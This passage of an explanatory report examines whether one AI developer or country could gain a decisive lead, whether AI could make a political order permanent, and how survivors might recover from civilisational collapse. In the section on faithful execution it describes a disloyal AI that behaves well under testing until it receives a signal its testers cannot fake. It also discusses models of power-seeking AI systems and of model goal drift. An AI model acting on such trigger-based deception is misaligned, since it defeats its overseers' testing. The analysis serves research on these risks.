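In the equations so far, each rival uses only its own discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo realized how much this assumption matters after finding a mistake in his own work.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might get far enough ahead even if, as Hanson expects, progress is spread over many firms that trade with and copy one another. He thought a 30-year lead was probably enough to conquer anyone during and after the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, and technology companies quite often have leads that long.

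In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo explained that he had confused leads in time with leads in ideas. If a project has 100 secret ideas and the world produces 100 a year, the project is a year ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead.

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's stock of ideas would grow faster than anyone else's, but its lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart on the motorway. If 90 percent of a project's new ideas instead come from discoveries that everybody can use, the leader's advantage in ideas still grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

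So a constant lead in time, as in the table of leader and follower, requires the leader to produce most of its own progress. Kokotajlo's revised guess was that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably still get a decisive advantage. When a commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he agreed that it might. In that case a shrinking lead in time would be less reassuring, since a five-week lead could include all the ideas that mattered.

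### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Davidson asks whether one country could grow until it produced more than 99 percent of world output. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Trade makes it harder for one country to get far ahead. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so under accelerating growth the bloc with more than half of world output pulls ahead. The United States produces about 25 percent, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson thinks it might pass 50 percent by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't increase eightfold, so the comparison works only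 if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does, rising from 1:3 to 8:3, or a 73 percent share. One historical case is also weak evidence for such a large jump. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of total output before the break would still have more than half afterward. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that kept it ahead.

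Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Followers can adopt technology without the cost of inventing it, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more time to think. The announcement made similar systems much easier for others to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one about four months later. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of an AI they pay to use, or take apart a robot they buy to see how it works.

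Even a large American lead in AI might leave most of the new industry abroad. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, the Germans might keep most of the profit. Washington could ban such sales, but that would mean giving up a great deal of money and perhaps losing the business to Chinese companies.

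Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort. So might a bloc of allies that agreed to exclude authoritarian countries, which he considers the most likely scenario. The smaller members would worry that the larger ones might later exclude them too, though he thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reduce this worry.

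A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected copying to be much less of a problem for the leader once AI systems replace human staff, because no employee would know any secrets to leak and no human spy could get a job in a data centre. He thought even a small nation might outgrow the world if it started far enough ahead and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. His view of copying is plausible for software secrets but less so for physical industry, because software progress may level off while factories still need years to multiply. The followers would then have AI about as good as the leader's and plenty of time to use it.

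Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably do it too, though he would bet against it. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. If a company bought $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. The company would also need the government not to intervene while it built enough industry to threaten the state.

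### How large the leads are now

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had no clear rival for about a year. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another repeatedly, and a new leader has rarely stayed ahead for more than a few months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best models with freely downloadable weights were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

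These figures cover only released models. A developer that keeps its best system for internal use may be further ahead than outsiders can tell. Test scores also may not measure the skills that matter most for research or war.

A seven-month lead would matter more if progress sped up. If AI made three years of progress in one, a seven-month lag would equal 21 months of progress at today's pace. If it made ten years of progress in one, the lag would equal nearly six years. Both calculations assume that the lag stays at seven months, and Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to doubt that. American and Chinese developers also still learn a good deal from each other's publications and products. This copying helps keep today's lags short, and the leader might later be able to stop it.

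Developers also report how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. At OpenAI, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI agents completed successfully.

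A rising share of AI-led work does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *feedback loop*, in which a technology's output helps to improve the technology, from a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Feedback loops are very common, and AI has long had them. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The paper treats this as a separate question from whether AI has automated all AI research.

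Those inputs are growing fast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together these amount to about a 13.5-fold increase a year, with algorithms accounting for roughly two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. So if the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to keep up the present pace, or about 1.7 times as fast if improvements made after training are counted. Either would be a big change, and the smallest initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden assume, a doubling, lies between the two.

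The size of today's leads in AI is good evidence that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage now, and fair evidence that several companies will be within a year of one another when AI takes over AI research. We can't tell from these leads whether being a few months ahead at that point would be enough to gain such an advantage.

### How long a lead would have to be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, offer a way to think about this. Their model concerns two AI systems that each want power, but its logic could apply to rival states or companies. The first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready and does nothing to one that has. The first system therefore ends up alone if:

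attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the leading system needs 30 days to prepare an attack and the second system needs 20 days to prepare a defence. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35 and it loses, even though defending is faster than attacking. If it is 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and it survives. The time the systems take to become powerful makes no difference in this model, as long as it is the same for both.

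Someone unsure of these times can still set a lower bound on the chance of a single winner by adding up the chances that the lag alone, or the defence time alone, exceeds the attack time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a person who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take only days puts that chance at 92 percent or more. Nearly all of that figure comes from assuming that the lag is much longer than the attack.

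That assumption is doubtful when the target is a nuclear power. Disarming one might require manufacturing a whole new arsenal. If that took two years, a seven-month lead would be enough only if the rival needed more than 17 months to prepare a defence. Nuclear submarines are already at sea, so the rival may start with part of its defence in place.

The model also leaves out bargaining, allies and attacks that only partly succeed. But it shows why knowing who is ahead, and by how much, isn't enough to tell whether the lead is decisive. A week's lead could be decisive in cyberwar but worthless in a war that required new factories.

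### How rivals could stop a leader

A rival that steals the leader's model weights immediately eliminates most of the leader's software advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen system, and may soon fall behind again. Theft helps most when a rival already has the computing power and lacks only the ideas.

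Controls on chips, by contrast, help the leader keep its rivals short of computing power. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Davidson thinks extending these controls is the most likely way for a bloc of allies to outgrow authoritarian countries. But the US government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

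Better algorithms also weaken chip controls over time. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. By then the leader would have a much better system, so controls could still preserve a gap. But they could only delay a determined country from reaching a given level of ability, including the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

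If theft fails, a rival might attack before the leader becomes too strong. Sabotage that both sides expect could deter a bid for supremacy, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but a preventive war would be an attempt to end one by force. States have fought such wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that it would happen with AI:

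- Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists.
- Cyberattacks might not destroy an AI programme.
- Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

They still think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

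The timing makes preventive war both less likely to work and more likely to start by mistake. In the worked example, the leader's advantage takes 0.5 time units to grow from 1.2 to 1.5 times the follower's strength, another 0.25 to reach 3 times, and only 0.05 more to reach 6 times. A rival that waits for clear proof would have almost no time left to act. If it acts early, it has to guess, because nobody can easily count this technology the way they can count missiles, and it may attack a leader that was never going to pull away.

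Fear could lead to war even if the leader in AI gained no real advantage. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if they used superintelligence. If he is right, the leader would find it very hard to disarm a nuclear power. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that suspected its deterrent was in danger might be quicker to use it in a crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

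### Whether racing would produce a winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead. He thought a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let it happen. They also doubt that an American government with a lead would use it to work on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A race would also leave every competitor less time to make its systems safe, so if one actor did get far ahead, it could be an AI that nobody controls.

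They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that the idea of such a race comes mostly from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. If so, the American lead may be partly due to China not trying as hard as it could. A leader that announces a race may shorten its own lead by persuading its rival to enter. China could also be racing in secret, in which case published models would be a poor guide to how far behind it is.

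### What would count as evidence

Some observations would make a single leader more likely, and others would make it less likely:

| What to watch | Favours one actor pulling ahead | Favours several staying close |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress at a developer whose staff and chips are not growing | It keeps accelerating | It slows down |
| Lags between developers, in months, as progress speeds up | They stay the same or grow | They shrink |
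| Where a leader's new ideas come from | Mostly its own secret research | Mostly public or shared work |
| Time needed to copy a new kind of AI system | Years | Weeks or months |
| Where robots and chip factories multiply | Inside one country or bloc | Across many countries |
| Results of military tests against modern defences | AI-designed attacks usually win | Cheap countermeasures defeat them |

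Some of these would be hard to observe in time. A company could run the first test today by letting its AI systems work for several months with a fixed number of chips and no new staff, then publishing how fast they improved. But a leader that found it was getting further ahead would have good reason to keep the result secret.

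## Could a political order be made permanent?

Most empires have ended within three centuries of their founding. Some writers think AI could keep a political order going for millions of years, because it could remove many of the causes that have brought states down.

### How long states have lasted

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied the statistics that medical researchers use to study death rates to 324 states from before 1800. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off, so a few states lasted far longer than usual. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

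Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible reasons, but survival statistics can't show which mattered. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found no sign that empires become more likely to end as they get older. The 168 empires studied lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, and their lifespans fit a constant risk of ending of about 0.34 percent a year, whatever the empire's age.

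The two studies may disagree partly because it is hard to say when a state ends. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which describes the data behind the study of 324 states, Kemp (2024) warns that an "end" may be anything from total collapse to a new ruling family. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. None of these measures tracks values. A new dynasty may keep the old laws and religion. Britain has been one continuous state since 1707, but British views on slavery, empire and who may vote have changed in that time.

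For modern regimes, *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* estimates a median lifetime of 244 years for a full democracy and about 69 for a full autocracy. These figures come from simulations based on past regime changes, and few democracies are old enough to test the 244-year estimate.

A constant risk of 1 percent a year also gives a half-life of 69 years. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)^t, and the half-life is about 0.693/p:

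| Yearly risk of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 298 (Ciliberti's average) | 206 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | About 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 years | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 99% |

For a political order to have a half-life of a million years, its annual risk of ending from all causes combined must be about 0.7 in a million, nearly 5,000 times lower than the average for Ciliberti's empires. An order that was perfectly safe from invasion but had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a successful revolt would have a half-life of about 700 years.

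### Why they ended

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have brought down governments or changed what they stood for, and argues that all four could matter less after AGI.

Interference from abroad can end a political order. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Foreigners can also undermine a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

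A world government would have no foreign rivals, but its size may cause other problems. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of the premodern Old World in which 30 percent of states, including all of the largest empires, collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires collapsed because their elites became too numerous for the opportunities available, which would not be a problem for a government whose officials were machines.

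Another cause is that rulers die and their successors want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Even so, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Many rulers don't die of old age. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently.

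New technology can also change what a society values. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. This source of change would disappear at *technological maturity*, when people or machines have invented every major technology. It might stop mattering earlier if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

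The last cause is revolt, which would be much harder against a regime that used loyal machines instead of human soldiers and officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones.

Past states had none of these tools, so their short lifespans are only weak evidence that a future state could not last much longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore argue directly that an AI-based institution could last, because it could preserve its founders' values, carry them out faithfully, and stop anyone from disrupting it. They claim only that this would be feasible with AGI, not that it is likely.

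### Preserving the founders' values

Writing preserves only a little of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about gene editing. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, such as digital copies of its founders or AI systems that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them.

Stored data decays, but copies can correct one another by majority vote, as in the records that distant colonies might carry. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only when at least two are:

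3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001 percent.

A machine has to compare the copies and repair them regularly. If 1 percent of digits flipped each year and nothing was repaired for a century, about 43 percent of the digits in each copy would be wrong, and voting among a few copies would barely help. But with yearly repairs and 31 copies, a record of a trillion digits would have about a three-in-a-million chance of picking up any error in a million years. More efficient codes can do this with much less storage.

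All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance that something ruins every copy at once, the error rate can never fall below 0.1 percent:

| Copies | Independent errors only | With a 0.1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 31 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys everything on it. Keeping copies in many places solves this problem, because only a worldwide event could then destroy them all. But this does not protect against a mistake that every copy contains. If the founders misdescribed what they wanted, or all the machines ran the same faulty software, error correction would preserve the mistake along with everything else.

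### Carrying them out faithfully

An institution could have a perfect record of its founders' values and still stop following them. To act on those values, it needs AI systems that share them and keep sharing them as they learn.

Finnveden and colleagues think that aligning AI for this purpose would be easier than aligning it in a race. The systems would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. They also would not have to share the founders' values exactly. If their job was to prevent the use of terrible weapons, it would not matter much if they judged a few borderline cases differently.

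Value drift is harder to rule out. Error correction guarantees that a program runs correctly, but the program may still change its goals as it learns. People seem to store their values in interconnected habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences sometimes change those values. The same might be true of AGI.

The main remedy, also suggested for distant colonies, is to start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it for a ruling. William MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Other systems could return to a tested state after each job, and supervisors who knew less about the job could check their work.

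But a fresh copy has to learn about the world before it can judge. Suppose the founders told it to preserve democracy, and a thousand years later it has to decide whether a mind that has split into ten copies gets ten votes. Its answer may depend on who explains the question. Finnveden and colleagues would start several copies, give them the arguments in different orders, and treat disagreement as a warning. They also suggest giving a less informed copy an accurate summary of what a better informed one wants. If the less informed copy is horrified, the other's values may have drifted, or it may have learned something, and this test can't always distinguish the two.

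Testing could also fail, because a disloyal AI could behave well until it received a signal that its testers could not fake. One such signal would be the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The testers might therefore have to read the AI's intentions from its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop AI whose intentions could be read this way.

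If an argument kept corrupting the institution's AI systems, their access to it could be blocked. At the extreme, the institution could stop philosophy, technology and all other social change so that no new questions arose. That would make drift much less likely, but few founders would want such a world. Constantly resetting and testing AI systems could also be a moral catastrophe if they were conscious.

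### How stable are the values of today's models?

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had AI models manage a simulated share portfolio. They told the models to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but all the newer models kept to it almost perfectly.

The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered off course. Several kept managing it the same way, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted in this and related tests. An institution could therefore go off course even if its AI systems never changed, because a new copy might pick up its predecessors' habits from their records. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may be more resistant.

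Those experiments concern goals that a model receives in its instructions. Other studies look at values that it acquires in training:

- *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that a model's values form early in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from example answers, and that later training on people's preferences changes them very little.
- *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which further fine-tuning quickly erased what earlier fine-tuning had taught, while behaviour from a model's initial training lasted much better.
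- *VISA* (2026) found that a model's values shifted sharply after fine-tuning on factual material.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines models that become misaligned on unrelated questions after training on insecure computer code. This happened late, after they had learned the task, and stopping the training early mostly prevented it.

The result in *VISA* is closest to the worry of Finnveden and colleagues, because a lasting institution has to keep learning facts. The finding about insecure code is more encouraging because it suggests that learning a task and losing good values can be separate processes.

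Drift also need not grow forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off in long conversations, and that reminding a model of its goal lowers the level. This could happen if, for example, each exchange added two units of drift and the model corrected 20 percent of the total each time. Drift would then settle at about ten units, or about five if reminders raised the correction to 40 percent.

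None of these experiments comes near the precision a million-year order would need. To be 95 percent confident that a system's yearly risk of drifting is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million system-years without a failure. They could run 3 million copies for one year, but if all the copies shared a flaw, the test would amount to far fewer than 3 million independent trials. It would also miss any drift that took 500 years to appear.

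An institution could tolerate less reliable AI systems if it reset them often and had them vote, as long as they did not all drift in the same direction.

### Preventing disruption

Finnveden and colleagues then imagine an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth, so only a global disaster, a deliberate attack or alien visitors could end it. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to face a lower risk, because it could not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun.

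To prevent attacks, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or around seven times world economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. After 20 years at the slowest of those rates, the cost would be about $19 trillion a year, and AGI might make the world much richer by then.

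The institution would probably need to do little more than stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. People could even keep the power to vote to change the institution's policies. Here, Finnveden and colleagues worry most about hacking, because an attack on a highly centralised world might succeed everywhere at once.

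They consider the arguments about preserving values and preventing disruption solid, but are somewhat less sure of the argument about faithful execution. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

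Their confidence in the million-year case depends heavily on stagnation, because an order that kept learning would face more of the drift they find hardest to rule out. Risks also add up over time. If an order's AI systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of abandoning their goals together, excellent error correction and complete military dominance would do little to preserve the order.

### Is stability bound to arrive eventually?

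*AGI and Lock-in* also offers a reason to expect stability. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, the probability that it has not yet done so is 37 percent after 1,000 years and about 0.005 percent after 10,000.

Karnofsky adds in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a society opposed to lock-in can change its mind at any time, whereas a few years of wanting lock-in might be enough to make it permanent.

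The arithmetic is right, but it relies on two assumptions. One is that the yearly chance does not fall. If it started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, perhaps because people got better at guarding against lock-in, society would have about an 82 percent chance of never settling. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states became permanently unlikely, that would itself be a minimal kind of stability. This is fair, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. A world that had permanently ruled out dictatorship would count as stable even if everything else kept changing.

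The argument also assumes that the state is stable. If societies entered it at 0.1 percent a year and left it at 0.34 percent, the rate at which empires ended in Ciliberti's study, they would spend only about 23 percent of their time in it. So the argument still depends on showing that AI could make an order last.

Even if both assumptions hold, we can't tell from the argument which stable state to expect. Suppose the 0.1 percent consists of a 0.06 percent chance of a lasting democracy and a 0.04 percent chance of a lasting dictatorship. Democracy would then come first 60 percent of the time. If the two figures were swapped, stability would be just as certain, but dictatorship would be the more likely result.

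### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events in our lifetimes could affect the value of the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He prefers the term *persistent path-dependence* to "lock-in", because an event can have lasting effects without fixing anything in place. For example, the future could be very different depending on whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, even if the dominant country's government later changed a great deal.

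He expects AI-run institutions to be one way this could happen, and adds several others:

- **Immortality:** if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with himself.
- **Designed populations:** a dictator would not need to spy on citizens whose makers had designed them to love the regime.
- **Self-modification:** a religious zealot could make his own faith immune to any evidence.

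Even well-meaning people could cause lasting harm if they designed their children to share their values. Some moral progress may happen only because new generations grow up seeing things differently.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is his own judgment and is not derived from a model. Suppose the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or worthless, with a value of 0, and that each is equally likely today. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reducing it by a third gives about 0.167, which corresponds to odds of 79 to 21 one way or the other. In this example, the century changes the odds a lot but does not settle the outcome.

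He also argues that a world government would not need to start with the technology for permanent rule. It might first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether it works depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before and carries a 10 percent risk of losing power. The government would pass a million years in its 17th period, but its chance of surviving all 17 periods would be about 17 percent. If it also halved the risk each time, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81 percent. It would therefore have to keep getting better at holding power, and one badly managed period could end its rule.

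### Hanson's objections and Karnofsky's doubts

Three years earlier, Hanson had objected to similar claims in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software, which can also last indefinitely, "consistently rots".

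The comparison with firms is less convincing than the one with software. Firms change partly because their staff retire and their customers go elsewhere, and neither would happen to an institution run by immortal machines with no competitors. An old program stops working as the systems around it change, even if its own code stays the same, so someone has to keep rewriting it. Unless it also stopped the world from changing, an AI-enforced constitution would likewise become useless without updates, and those updates might alter its purpose.

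Hanson also thinks permanent rule would first require one power to take over the world, and he doubts any AI project could get far enough ahead to do that. He adds that even a lasting world power would probably meet aliens in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree about the aliens, but a billion years of rule would still matter.

MacAskill would like the world to spend centuries reflecting before it commits to anything, and accepts that this would require locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson's most troubling objection is that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations for that long could lock in its own values instead. He says competition might also make everyone's values converge, but he expects central regulation to do so much faster.

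Karnofsky, whose essays argue that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of their weakest points and called his original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could greatly reduce most of the forces that have changed societies, including ageing, natural disasters and the limited reach of governments. He thinks competition between societies is much harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

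He therefore describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. Military competition might continue and fill the galaxy with beings that do little except work and fight for resources. Or the future might stay open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two. He thinks this century could matter enormously if it decides which of these we get, even if the result is the open one. He is far from confident about this, but says most of his case for the century's importance does not depend on lock-in.

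### How a plural order could become permanent

A plural order could last despite competition if the competitors could bind themselves to keep the peace. Forethought describes how two countries might do this. They would agree on a treaty, build an AGI that understood it and had the goal of enforcing it, and check that every military and police AI in both countries would obey it. Neither government could then order its forces to break the treaty.

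This would be a more powerful version of a treaty bot, and neither side can yet reliably check such a machine for hidden flaws. If it had enough authority, it would also unite the two countries under one system.

A treaty could make borders permanent and leave everything inside them open to change. Each country could also use AI to lock in its own constitution, as long as it stayed independent. The world would then have many political philosophies, but people born under one of them might have no way to change it.

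A division of territory could last without a treaty if defence were always easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, until somebody invented a way past them. At technological maturity there would be no more such inventions, so if defenders had the advantage then, they would keep it. Karnofsky suggests that the great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy and never enter one another's territory, and the distances between stars could help keep them apart. MacAskill points out that the first division would then matter enormously. If star systems went to whoever arrived first, the groups with the most power when settlement began could hold nearly everything indefinitely, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

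Having more members could make a political order either less or more durable. Suppose ten powers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of breaking down. If any breakdown would destroy the whole order, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000 per year, and the order's half-life is about 69,000 years, compared with 693,000 for a single power. If the other members could contain the damage and restore the fallen one, the order might last far longer than any one power would alone. They would lose much of that protection if they all relied on the same AI models, because a single flaw could then bring them all down at once.

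## What a collapse of civilisation would change

If one political order ran the whole world and failed everywhere at once, the farms, power grids and hospitals it managed might fail with it. That would be a *collapse of civilisation*, the loss of large-scale institutions and industry across the world. According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse more generally, as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote two studies of the subject, uses a stricter test, under which nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, must produce little or nothing for more than six months.

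The fall of a single state is a much smaller event than the collapse of a civilisation. Kemp (2025) writes in *Goliath's Curse* that most states that ended did so without a wider societal collapse, in which government, economy and population break down together. Bostrom observes in *The Future of Humanity* that every past collapse was local, so other advanced societies could carry on. Extinction differs from both because nobody would be left to rebuild.

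A collapse before superintelligence is built would postpone the question of who governs once it exists. A collapse during the race to build it could settle that question by ruining some competitors. A collapse after it is built might end a political order that would otherwise have lasted for millions of years.

### Would survivors recover?

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes. One kills half of humanity and leaves buildings and climate intact. Another kills 90 percent and brings a nuclear winter. The worst kills 99.99 percent, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks extinction within a generation is unlikely in all three cases, though much more likely in the last than in the other two. She thinks it becomes more likely than not if the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

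Leftover supplies would feed people for perhaps one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish, and more than a billion subsistence farmers already know how to grow their own food. However, Rodriguez cites well-equipped explorers, such as those on the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, who died in places where local people lived comfortably.

Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people are left, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, independently of the others:

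| How the survivors are divided | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | About 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

She doubts that a group of a million would be nearly that likely to vanish. The result would be worse if one cause, such as a long winter, hit every group at once, but most droughts and floods do not.

In a second study, drafted in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated how long it would take to get industry back from the level of hunter-gatherers. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects survivors to farm again wherever the climate allows it. Industry began only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about how lucky that was. She therefore uses two averages for the time from farming to industry: 10,000 years, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then adjusts these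 for what survivors would inherit:

| What differs the second time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

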